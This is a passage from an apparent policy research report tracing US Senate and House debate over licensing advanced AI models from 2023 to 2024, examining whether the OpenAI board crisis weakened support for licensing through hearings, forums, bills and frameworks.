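The senators seemed to prefer small additions to existing law. Todd Young of Indiana, one of the Republicans helping Schumer, said experts had persuaded him that existing law would cover "the vast majority" of concerns. Several of his colleagues wanted a privacy law, which Congress had been trying to pass for years. Peter Welch, one of the four senators who had endorsed licensing, attended but did not speak.

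The strongest attack on licensing that day came in writing from Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the full Commerce Committee. In a statement printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he urged lawmakers to "pause before we regulate" and complained that the Biden administration and some members of Congress had "embraced doomsday AI scenarios" to justify more regulation. He called several of the resulting proposals "extremely onerous," including licensing and a new agency. He also rejected Espinel's milder approach, mandatory impact assessments.

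Cruz's statement is important evidence against the backlash explanation because it shows a leading Republican attacking licensing as a product of exaggerated fears about AI more than two months before the firing. The board crisis could have made his argument easier to make, but it did not prompt it. He also had influence over a committee that would probably have had a say in any broad AI law.

His statement alone doesn't show how many Republicans agreed with him. Young, who was on the same committee, rejected the most alarming predictions more gently, saying that nobody knew what future AI would bring. He accepted that Congress might need to fill some gaps in the law. But neither man's approach left much room for a general license, and its supporters would have needed at least some Republican votes beyond Hawley's and Graham's.

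### The forum of September 13

The next day, Schumer held the first of his nine AI Insight Forums. He told reporters that more than 60 senators attended the morning session, according to Axios. The more than 20 guests included Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Arvind Krishna of IBM. Schumer had also invited civil rights and labor representatives, the head of the Motion Picture Association and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studied bias in algorithms.

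Each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, after which Schumer and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, led a discussion. Senators could not question the guests directly. The meeting was closed to the public, so most of what is known about it comes from participants who spoke to reporters.

Schumer asked everyone in the room whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI. "Every single person raised their hands," he said afterward, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says*. But some guests had suggested licensing, others testing or different approaches, and "no consensus emerged yet."

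The show of hands is poor evidence of support for licensing. Jalonick and O'Brien reported that Krishna spoke against requiring licenses at the same meeting. If Schumer's account of the vote was accurate, Krishna also raised his hand, and he could have done so sincerely because IBM opposed licenses but not all regulation. Someone who favored only a law against fake election videos could also have raised a hand.

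Musk came closer to endorsing a new regulator. He told reporters that AI needed "a referee" and that he thought Congress or the administration would probably create an agency. But he wanted the government to study the technology first, then propose rules and hear the industry's objections. He compared the debate to the one over seat belts in the 1960s, when carmakers resisted a measure that saved lives.

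The lack of agreement among the guests is also weak evidence of how senators would have voted. Schumer had asked executives and advocates for their views and deliberately included people who disagreed. IBM and Microsoft had taken opposite sides on licensing since May, so a consensus after a few hours would have been surprising. The forum mainly showed that the industry was still divided.

Schumer's own comments were slightly encouraging for supporters of licensing. In June, he had left licensing out of his principles for AI legislation. In September, he called whether to create a new agency "one of the biggest questions we have to answer." Axios reported that the afternoon session would allow more detailed discussion of regulatory questions, including licensing. When Schumer briefed reporters afterward, he said the session had covered health care and workers who might lose their jobs. Licensing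 may also have come up, but he did not emphasize it.

Schumer was also in less of a hurry than Blumenthal. He said legislation would take longer than days or weeks but should not take years, and he warned that the European Union had moved too fast. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought Congress could finish AI legislation within the next year. Schumer wanted quick action only on the use of AI to deceive voters before the 2024 election.

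### Criticism of the forum and criticism of licensing

Several senators criticized the forum, but most of their complaints were not about licensing. The main remarks appear in reports by the Associated Press and Axios, and in Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans*.

| Senator | View of the forum | View of licensing or regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren | Objected that senators had to sit and listen without asking questions | Had joined Graham in proposing a new digital regulator |
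| Josh Hawley | Stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" | Thought licensing could be "sensible" if it made companies more open |
| Lindsey Graham | Stayed away, and compared the forum to asking beer distributors how to solve alcohol problems | Had endorsed AI licenses in May |
| Marco Rubio | Stayed away because he did not find the panel interesting | Thought licensing could put the United States at a disadvantage |
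| Todd Young | Helped Schumer to organize it | Wanted action, but no broader than necessary |
| Mike Rounds | Led it with Schumer | Wanted to encourage AI while dealing with privacy and data transparency |

Warren, Hawley and Graham all wanted Congress to be tougher on technology companies, and they disliked the forum because it gave those companies private access to the Senate. Hawley asked why senators would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" to advise them and then shut out the public. At his own hearing the day before, he had thanked Smith for answering questions publicly. All three senators supported licensing, and their criticism of the forum was not a sign that they opposed it.

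Rubio, a Florida Republican, objected to licensing itself, arguing that the US government would have no control over companies using AI in China, India or elsewhere, so American firms could fall behind. The objection is strongest for products sold abroad. A licensing requirement could bind foreign companies that wanted to sell their models in the United States, as drug approval does, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from building a better model for use in China.

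Rubio criticized the panel, saying that large companies favored regulation "because they're the only ones who can afford to deal with regulators." Critics had been making this moat argument since May. Hawley shared the suspicion but still backed licensing, whereas Rubio gave no sign that a better-designed license would satisfy him.

Young and Rounds were harder to classify. Young told reporters that "we should be skeptical of government," but he also saw a danger in doing nothing. He said that without rules, the incentives favored companies that released their models quickly, and that some companies were holding back advanced models until a regulatory system existed. This is a reasonable argument for common rules before release. But Young did not say those rules should include a license, and his comments at the Commerce hearing suggest he would have looked to existing law first.

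### Was licensing "gaining momentum"?

On September 15, Communications Daily wrote that a licensing system for AI was "gaining momentum." It cited a bill from Graham and Warren, which it described as the first to envision AI licensing, and comments from Blumenthal and Hawley. The article also reported Rubio's objection.

The claim was fair in one sense, because licensing had moved forward from one hearing to the next. Blumenthal and Hawley had doubted the idea of a licensing agency in May, but they now had a written plan that put licensing first. Microsoft's president had endorsed it under oath, and Schumer was treating a new agency as a serious question.

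But Graham, Blumenthal and Hawley had endorsed licensing by the end of July, and Warren was already working with Graham. The article names no new supporter from another committee or from the House. Even Hawley, who had published a licensing plan the week before, sounded lukewarm. His condition was that a license should provide transparency into a company's operations, which again made licensing sound like a disclosure rule.

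Opposition, by contrast, was becoming easier to identify. Few members of Congress had spoken publicly against licensing over the summer, but in the second week of September, Cruz condemned it in an official statement and Rubio gave reporters a reason to oppose it. Both were influential Republicans, and neither had previously supported licensing. They may have opposed it all along and had no reason to say so until Blumenthal and Hawley produced a plan.

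The two developments are compatible, because having a published outline made licensing easier both to promote and to attack. "Momentum" reasonably described the attention licensing was getting, but not any growth in the number of senators prepared to vote for it.

The House showed no sign of joining the Senate's effort that week. On September 14, an Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on how federal agencies were using AI. According to Mintz, members discussed training government workers and did not focus on new legislation. Schumer told reporters that the Republican speaker, Kevin McCarthy, had been "very encouraging" about the Senate's work on AI, but he was referring to the general effort, not licensing.

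A different proposal advanced further in the same few days. On September 12, Republicans Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrats Klobuchar and Chris Coons introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates in political ads. Hawley called it "modest" and "common sense." Two days later, Schumer and Rounds both named this danger as one of the first that Congress should tackle.

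## Did any licensing measure advance before 17 November 2023?

No licensing measure advanced in Congress before the board crisis. The three main bills of 2023 for a new digital regulator or an AI commission went no further than being sent to a committee. Only one included a license, and it was for companies that run very large online platforms, not for developers of AI models. Blumenthal and Hawley had a plan to license frontier models but had not turned it into a bill. Other senators and the White House were working on milder measures, one of which was introduced in the Senate two days before Altman's firing.

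### Three bills for a new commission

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors | What it would license | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act (S. 1671) | May 18, 2023 | Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, both Democrats | Nothing; a commission would write rules for digital platforms | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, May 18, 2023 |
| National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223) | June 20, 2023 | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Ken Buck (Republican) and nine others | Nothing; a temporary commission would advise Congress | Referral to the House Science Committee, June 20, 2023 |
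| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (S. 2597) | July 27, 2023 | Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) and Lindsey Graham (Republican) | Operators of "dominant platforms" | Referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, July 27, 2023 |

Bennet's bill was older than the debate over licensing. He first introduced it in 2022, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023), which reported that his idea "gained steam" after Altman's testimony. Two days after that hearing, he reintroduced it with more explicit language on AI. Welch, who had just endorsed AI licenses, was his only cosponsor.

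The bill would have created a five-member commission to regulate digital platforms. *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), the bill's text in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, lists mostly social media harms, such as disinformation, addiction and the collapse of local journalism, and warns that generative AI could magnify them. The commission could have required the most important platforms to have their algorithms audited and to publish assessments of how harmful content spreads. A chatbot company might have had to follow these rules, but it would not have needed permission to release a model. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB1671* (2023).

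Lieu's bill attracted the broadest support of the three. LegiScan's *US HB4223* (2023) lists eleven sponsors, six Democrats and five Republicans. They proposed a commission of 20 experts, with each party choosing half. Under the *National AI Commission Act* (2023), these experts would have recommended how the government should regulate AI and considered whether it could set up a body to oversee powerful general-purpose systems. They could have recommended licensing, but Congress would have had to pass another law to introduce it.

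Even if Congress had enacted the bill on the day Lieu introduced it, the commission would have had until August 2024 to deliver its final report. In early July, Mintz's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) called the bill's future uncertain because Schumer had announced his own strategy and House leaders had shown no sign of support.

### What Warren and Graham would have licensed

The Warren-Graham bill was known as an AI licensing bill. Communications Daily described it that way in September, and a former White House adviser titled her analysis of it *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*. Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* noted that other bills from that summer had similar provisions, including a new commission, and that the license helped distinguish this one.

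The *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* would have required companies to get a license because of their size. A platform owned by a publicly traded company would count as dominant if it had at least 50 million monthly users in the United States, or 100,000 business users, and either a billion users worldwide or an owner with annual US sales or a stock market value above $550 billion. For private companies, the bill lowered the user thresholds to 25 million users or 75,000 business users, and the financial threshold to $30 billion in assets or earnings.

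These numbers don't measure what an AI model can do or how much computing power its developer used. A small company could have trained a model more capable than GPT-4 without a license, and a very large shopping site with no advanced AI would have needed one.

Some chatbots could still have fallen under the bill. In *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, Lenhart (2023) thought the bill's definition of a platform would probably include generative AI tools, since it covers services that answer users' queries with a large volume of information. The bill also treats a right to 25 percent of a company's profits as control. If Microsoft's deal with OpenAI gave it that share, Microsoft might have needed a license because of ChatGPT. Smaller AI companies would not have needed one, but Lenhart noted that they would still have had to follow the bill's privacy rules,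 including a duty not to design services likely to injure people.

The licensing office could not have turned a company away, because under the bill it "shall grant a license to each operator" of a dominant platform. The commission could revoke a license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had caused significant harm, if the company had not dealt with the causes. After the office asked for revocation, the company would have six months to respond and the commission another six months to rule, and the license would remain valid for a year after the ruling. A company could therefore keep operating for two years, or longer if it went to court.

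This was close to the revocable license Graham had asked for in May, but the bill applied his idea to platforms and did little about AI. The commission could have required dominant platforms to notify it of AI processes they made available to the public, and it would have had an AI advisory board. Neither provision would have let officials block the release of a dangerous model.

The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, where licensing had its strongest supporters. Yet LegiScan's *US SB2597* (2023) lists only Warren and Graham as sponsors. Other senators may have declined to sign for reasons other than licensing, since the bill was 158 pages long and also covered antitrust, privacy and content moderation. Still, it was the only one of the three bills that a senator could join to support a license of any kind.

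### The framework did not become a bill

Blumenthal had hoped to turn his and Hawley's framework into detailed legislation by the end of 2023. By November 17, ten weeks after publishing the framework, they had not introduced a bill. AGORA's September 2024 copy of the framework, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), was still the same five-part outline.

Ten weeks is not long to prepare a licensing bill, especially since Ossoff's question about which models to cover still had no good answer. The two senators had introduced a bill on lawsuits in June, but it dealt with a single legal protection and did not require a new agency, so the delay is weak evidence that they were losing interest. Because their licensing plan had not been introduced as a bill, it could not gain or lose cosponsors, and its lack of them does not show whether colleagues were turning away.

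A survey of federal AI proposals that TIME published in late October described eight bills and frameworks, only one of which would have required AI developers to get a license. The others included proposals for disclaimers on political ads made with AI, assessments of biological risks, computing power for academic researchers, and retraining for workers. TIME chose examples and did not count every bill, so one in eight is not a reliable estimate of licensing's share. But the list does show that licensing had to compete with many other proposals for the limited time Congress would spend on AI.

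### Opposition in the House

A licensing agency would also have needed House approval. In *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress*, Grisales reported on NPR on September 14 that Speaker Kevin McCarthy opposed a new regulatory agency for AI. The McCarthy remarks she broadcast were about using AI to save the government money and improve its services.

Schumer gave Grisales a more hopeful account. He said that when he and McCarthy spoke in July, the speaker was "enthusiastic" about a forum with technology executives and thought the House should do something on AI. Both accounts can be true, because McCarthy could have wanted an AI law without a new regulator. But the speaker has great influence over which bills reach the House floor, so McCarthy's opposition, which predated the board crisis by two months, was a serious obstacle to an agency.

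McCarthy had more urgent problems that September. The government was 16 days from running out of money when Grisales filed her report, and he had just moved ahead with an impeachment inquiry into President Biden. On October 3, the House removed him as speaker. It could do very little other business until it elected his successor, Mike Johnson, on October 25.

The three weeks without a speaker probably did little harm to licensing in particular. No licensing bill was awaiting a House vote, and Senate committees could have continued to work on one. The vacancy mostly caused delay, which affected every other AI proposal too. McCarthy's opposition is stronger evidence about support for licensing because he objected to a new agency while remaining open to other work on AI.

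### The forums move on to funding

On October 24, Schumer held his second AI Insight Forum, on innovation. At the first, everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI. At the second, according to TIME, all 21 guests raised a hand when he asked whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding.

Mike Rounds, one of the senators leading the forums with Schumer, said afterward that AI development would require $8 billion the next year, $16 billion the year after and $32 billion in the third year. The estimates came from a national security commission's 2021 report. Funding was an easier goal than licensing because guests could support research whether they wanted strict rules or none. Supporters of licensing were still trying to agree on who would need a license.

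Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, also reported that industry guests focused on research funding. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought this focus appealed to Schumer, who saw the forums as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funded the semiconductor industry. If she was right, he had in mind a law that would provide funding as well as set rules.

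The guests still disagreed about how much regulation was reasonable. One guest, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had published a manifesto a week earlier that, in Miller's words, "appeared to equate AI regulation with murder." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told TIME he was pleasantly surprised by how forcefully many business guests called for regulation.

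Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that he had tried to raise the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence" at the private Senate meeting but that another guest had shut him down. His institute had organized the March letter calling for a pause. This is only his account, but it suggests that a prominent safety advocate was struggling to be heard in the Senate more than three weeks before the OpenAI board crisis.

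Schumer and the three senators leading the forums with him also had their own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. As Miller describes it, the bill would set up a program to reward people who find security flaws, and require reports on data sharing, AI in finance and military uses of AI. It did not include a licensing requirement. The four senators chose the bill's contents, so it is better evidence of what they were ready to propose than anything their guests said. The bill was modest, though, and they may have intended to add more ambitious measures later.

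Four more forums followed on November 1 and 8, covering workers, high-impact uses of AI, elections, and privacy and liability. Miller's lists of issues discussed include audits, mandatory risk assessments and tiers of risk, but not licensing. Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge came closest to licensing when he argued for an expert regulator of digital platforms. Arvind Narayanan, who had written in June that licensing would not work, told senators to consider minimum performance requirements for AI used in especially important decisions.

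Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on lawsuits was better received at the November 8 forum on privacy and liability. Many guests argued that Section 230 should not protect generative AI, and one cited the bill in her written statement. Hawley had preferred lawsuits as the remedy since May.

The absence of licensing from these discussions is limited evidence of fading interest, because guests who came to talk about hiring software or deceptive election ads had little reason to propose licenses for frontier models. Licensing was most likely to come up at Schumer's separate forum on "doomsday scenarios," which he had planned since June but did not hold until December, after the crisis.

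### The executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, but developers did not need permission to train or release a model. The reports had to cover their large training runs, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense.

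The reporting requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested the first number in July as one of the thresholds for identifying frontier models. The White House thus adopted an idea from the licensing debate but attached a much lighter requirement to it. The order resembled the disclosure step in OpenAI's June proposal but did not include the license that was to follow that step.

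Biden would almost certainly have needed a law from Congress to create an agency that could refuse to approve models, whereas the Defense Production Act already let him demand information. The order therefore does not show that he had considered licensing and rejected it. A supporter of licensing could reasonably have welcomed the order, because officials need to know who is training large models before they can license them.

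The order may also have made a law seem less urgent, but there was little sign of this at the forum on high-impact AI two days later. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told Miller she had worried that the order would affect the discussion, but "it did not at all." She thought the order was still too general, while the guests were making more concrete proposals. Her comment is limited evidence about licensing because the guests mainly discussed areas such as housing, hiring and finance.

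### Self-certification

On November 15, two days before the firing, six senators introduced a bill that would make companies comply in a different way. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, led it with Amy Klobuchar. Republicans Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito and Democrats John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján joined them. All six served on the Commerce Committee, which would consider the bill.

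The bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023), has separate rules for two groups of AI systems, based on how people use them. "High-impact" systems help decide who gets housing, a job, credit, education, health care or insurance. A company would have to send the Commerce Department a report on such a system's design and safety plans before deploying it, and again every year.

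The rules would be stricter for "critical-impact" systems, which are used for criminal justice, critical infrastructure such as power grids, or identifying people by their biometric data without their consent. A company would have to assess the risks at least 30 days before releasing the system to the public and then at least every two years. The Commerce Department would also write testing standards, and the company would certify that its system met them.

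However, the department could not refuse approval. Under the bill, it "may not prohibit" a company, on the basis of the risk report, from releasing a critical-impact system. Officials might not even have the report when the system was released, because the company would have 90 days after completing its assessment to submit it. A company that finished the assessment 30 days before release could have the system on the market for 60 days before the report was due.

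Companies could face fines of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever was greater. The department could also bar a company from deploying a critical-impact system, but only if the company had intentionally broken the law. Officials couldn't block a system simply because they thought it was too dangerous.

Under the bill, capabilities alone would not make a new frontier model critical-impact. The Future of Life Institute recommended adding advanced general-purpose AI to the definition and letting the department keep a system off the market if its reported risks were unacceptable. Together, these changes would have brought the bill close to licensing.

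The sponsors offered self-certification as an alternative to licensing. According to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI*, they argued that it would create fewer government bottlenecks and leave more room for innovation. FedScoop's *Klobuchar and Thune introduce foundational AI legislation* described the bill as part of a "light-touch" approach and quoted Thune's wish to "limit government intervention." Victoria Espinel of the software trade group BSA had recommended something similar to a Commerce subcommittee in September.

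Klobuchar also belonged to Blumenthal's subcommittee and had attended its AI hearings in May, July and September without taking a position on licensing. She then put her name to a broad AI bill that did not require a license. Blumenthal had failed to recruit a colleague who had heard much of the case for licensing, though her choice was not a reversal, since she had never endorsed it.

MeriTalk reported that Thune and Klobuchar's bill had been in the works since at least the summer, so it was not a response to the board crisis. In October, TIME had also mentioned a "light touch" self-certification bill as a rival to the licensing framework. If the senators had introduced their bill two weeks later, it could easily have looked like a retreat from licensing after the firing.

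### Waning interest or normal slowness?

The agency bills were not late by the ordinary pace of Congress. A party leader and five other members of the relevant committee backed the Thune-Klobuchar bill, but the committee took eight and a half months to approve it, on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan's *US SB3312* (2023). On the day of the firing, Warren and Graham's bill was less than four months old and Bennet's was six months old, so even a popular bill could have been waiting for a committee vote.

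The proposed ban on deceptive AI-generated election ads was one such bill. It had bipartisan sponsors, Schumer's interest and Microsoft's endorsement. But Klobuchar, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for federal elections, said on November 8 that the bill needed more sponsors before the committee might take it up.

Before the crisis, observers also expected slow progress. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists compared Schumer's plan to the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act, which took years. Klon Kitchen of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies told TIME in October that ambitious legislation would become much harder in 2024 because of the presidential election. He thought Congress would probably end up with "incremental, narrow fixes." Under the backlash explanation, the firing caused a similar outcome, but Kitchen had predicted it more than three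 weeks earlier for other reasons.

The usual pace of Congress doesn't fully explain the lack of progress. A senator can cosponsor a bill without waiting for a committee or a party leader, yet Warren and Graham found no third sponsor in the sixteen weeks before the firing. McCarthy's opposition to an agency and the Commerce senators' choice of self-certification were decisions about what kind of law to support, so the pace of Congress doesn't explain them either.

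However, none of this clearly shows that support was fading. No sponsor withdrew from an agency bill or removed its licensing provision before November 17, and neither McCarthy nor the Commerce senators had previously backed licensing. The bills suggest that support for licensing had never been widespread.

The Thune-Klobuchar bill got further than the bills for a new regulator, though it did not become law. The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), reached the Senate calendar on December 18, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. The bill had started with six sponsors, while Warren and Graham were still the only sponsors of theirs.

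## Did licensing fare differently after the crisis?

Licensing still had support in Congress after the board crisis. In April 2024, four senators who had not been among its supporters in 2023 proposed requiring developers to get a license before releasing the most advanced models. Bills with broader backing did not include licensing, as had been the case before the crisis. A sharper turn against regulation came in 2025, under a new administration. By September 2026, senators were negotiating over a government power to block unsafe models.

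### The first week

Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, took the turmoil as a reason to legislate, telling Axios that he saw more need than ever for Congress to establish "some rules of the road" on AI's risks. Amy Klobuchar drew a similar lesson. Mike Rounds, one of the senators leading the AI Insight Forums, praised Altman. A senator could think well of Altman and still not want to leave safety to one company's board. Warner and Klobuchar were talking about rules in general, so their remarks don't show whether either wanted licenses.

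The Democratic aide who told Axios that policy work would continue explained that congressional offices were responding to what AI companies made, not to who ran them, and that another company would "become the poster child" for AI. If lawmakers were acting because of ChatGPT, which had been on the market for a year, a dispute among OpenAI's directors gave them no reason to stop.

Politico reported that the crisis might either raise concern in Washington about existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) or discredit that concern. In the first week, nobody could know which would happen. According to the backlash explanation, the crisis discredited the concern.

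Some people in Washington worried about market power instead. Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft, and a vice president of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told Axios that the move "cements concentration." Steve Weber, a professor at Berkeley, called it "a de facto acquisition" that regulators should examine. This reaction could have weakened support for licensing even without a backlash against safety advocates, because critics already suspected that licenses would protect the biggest companies. But much of the worry depended on Altman joining Microsoft, and he returned to OpenAI within days.

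### The December forums

Schumer held the last two AI Insight Forums on December 6, one on "doomsday scenarios" and the other on national security. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, he opened the first by asking every guest for their "p(doom)," or how likely they thought artificial general intelligence was to be disastrous for humanity. The answers varied widely, and some guests declined to give one.

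Schumer had planned a forum on this subject since June, so his holding it is weak evidence about the effect of the firing. His opening question is stronger evidence, because if the crisis had made existential risk an embarrassing topic in the Senate, the majority leader would hardly have started with it less than three weeks later.

Schumer came away somewhat reassured, telling reporters that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected. That may have weakened the case for a license in his mind, since its main purpose was to prevent catastrophes. But the change came from what the guests told him about AI, and he did not connect it with events at OpenAI. After the national security forum, he emphasized agreement on more money for defense AI, much as the October forum had produced agreement on research funding.

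Rounds said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but wouldn't name them. He wanted the committees to treat the ideas as their own, and thought this would be harder if the group claimed ownership early. He was relaxed about the European Union's AI Act, then nearly final, because he expected strict European rules to push AI development toward the United States. He did not want American rules to "chase AI development to our adversaries."

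In closing, Schumer said that Congress would now draft "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation," but admitted that dealing with every issue might be extremely difficult. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests over the nine sessions and found the senators well informed and mostly in agreement. Before the seventh forum, Todd Young had been surprised at how little disagreement there was about the government's role. A guest at that forum told Lazzaro that he saw contention among the panelists but none among the senators. The senators mostly listened, so they had few occasions to disagree. The two forums where licensing was most likely to come up, in September and December, ended without Schumer announcing a position on it.

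### A license for future models

On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a framework for regulating frontier models. The text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) is the clearest licensing proposal by any group of senators in the two years after Altman's request. It addresses the risk that someone could use AI to help create biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

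Under the senators' proposal, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. A developer would have to notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model against theft and leaks. Before releasing it, the developer would have to pass an evaluation and "obtain a license from the oversight entity." Officials could consider only whether the safeguards were sufficient, so they could not refuse a license over, say, a model's politics.

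The license would come in tiers. A low-risk model could get a license for open release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or restricted public use.

| | Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Future models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if they are general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development |
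| When a developer needs the license | Not stated | Before release |
| Main condition | Programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | Sufficient safeguards against four kinds of threat |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Open release allowed for low-risk models |
| Who issues the license | An independent oversight body | One of four options, including existing departments |

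The proposal had developed considerably since the framework from Senator Blumenthal's office. The four senators wanted officials to evaluate the model's safeguards as well as the company's procedures. They also directly answered Jon Ossoff's question about which models to cover, by borrowing the threshold in Biden's executive order and promising to review it regularly. Small companies and most open developers would have fallen below that threshold.

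Some of the older objections still applied to the framework. A computing threshold would miss a model that was good at designing viruses but trained with little computing power, the case Brad Smith had called a conundrum. The senators also did not define "sufficient" safeguards, so the officials running the evaluations would have had to make the hardest decisions.

The senators left open who those officials would be. Congress could create an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It could also give the job to the Commerce Department, which already had NIST and an export control bureau; to the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long handled nuclear secrets; or to a new agency. Developers would have needed a license under any of the four options.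 The senators thus separated licensing from the creation of a new agency, which Altman had proposed together in May 2023. Google and Kevin McCarthy had opposed a new agency.

Romney said that he and his colleagues had spent "the last several months" on the framework. They were therefore working on a licensing plan during the winter when, according to the backlash explanation, such plans should have been losing their appeal. They may have begun before the firing, but they could have dropped the license afterwards and kept it.

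The senators didn't advertise the licensing proposal, however. The press release from Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes "federal oversight" and "safeguards" but never uses the word "license." All four senators presented the plan as a matter of national security and promised to protect American innovation. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator King's office, introduced him as co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which deals with cyberattacks. Perhaps the senators thought "license" had become an unpopular word, and if so, the moat argument of 2023 had given them enough reason to avoid it.

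Safety advocates were still taking part in the debate. A week earlier, the Center for AI Policy had announced a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. In the announcement, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *RTFB*, the group promised a "comprehensive framework for regulating advanced AI systems." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, sent comments on the senators' plan. It was "heartened" by the plan and called it one of the first in Congress to directly address extreme risks (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's chief executive had also taken part in one of Schumer's forums. Lawmakers had not shut the advocates out, though none of this shows that they followed the advocates' advice.

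### Did Young and Cantwell also propose licensing?

Some evidence suggests that a second licensing plan was under way that week. *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for 'advanced' AI systems* (2024), published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals on April 18, summarized a Politico report that Young and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, planned to introduce a bill "establishing a licensing regime" for deploying advanced AI models. If the report was right, licensing had gained the support of one of Schumer's three partners and the chair of the committee most likely to handle an AI law, which would be its biggest advance since Altman's testimony.

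The Future of AI Innovation Act, which the two senators introduced the same day, required no license. It would have given a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had recently set up within NIST. According to MeriTalk, the institute would develop "voluntary guidelines and standards" with companies and federal agencies. The bill also provided for testing programs, prize competitions, public data sets and cooperation with allies. In a press release carried by PublicNow (2024), John Hickenlooper, who cosponsored the bill with Marsha Blackburn, likewise said that it "authorizes" the institute to develop standards and promote research.

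The R Street Institute, which thought licensing should be a "non-starter," read the bill the same way. Its *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2024), published a week later, welcomed the fact that "most of the major new bills avoid formal AI licensing schemes" and placed the Cantwell-Young bill among the measures based on voluntary standards. The institute's analyst would have had reason to object to any licensing requirement he found in the bill.

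The most likely explanation is a mix-up with the Romney framework. The IAPP summary covered both proposals in two sentences, and its description of a license for deploying advanced models closely fits the framework but hardly fits the bill. An early draft of the Young and Cantwell bill may also have contained a license that the sponsors removed. That would be evidence of a retreat after the crisis, although it wouldn't show what caused it. But the bill appeared on the same day as the IAPP summary, so such a late change seems less likely than an error. In either case, Young and Cantwell can't be counted as supporters of licensing.

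### Before and after

In May 2024, Schumer, Rounds, Young and Martin Heinrich, the fourth senator in the group, published their roadmap for AI policy. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that the roadmap left most of the bill-writing to the committees. Supporters of licensing had hoped for more from the Senate's leaders, but Young had described this division of labor in June 2023, and Rounds had repeated it that December. The group had never adopted licensing, so the roadmap is not evidence that they abandoned it.

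In other respects, the six months before the firing look much like the six months after it. Hawley and Blumenthal published a licensing framework for frontier models before the firing, and four other senators published a more detailed one afterward. Thune and Klobuchar's broad bill, from the earlier period, relied on self-certification, while Young and Cantwell's, from the later one, relied on voluntary standards. The number of senators who had publicly backed some form of AI licensing doubled from four to eight, still a small share of the Senate's hundred members.

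R Street's case against licensing had not changed much either. The group argued that licenses would burden companies, hurt competition and set off long political fights that could delay any law. It quoted Warner, who had warned a journalist, "If we try to overreach, we may come up with goose eggs." Warner had called for rules more urgently than most after the firing, so he had evidently not turned against regulation. He was worried about getting enough votes in an election year, with 102 federal AI bills already pending.

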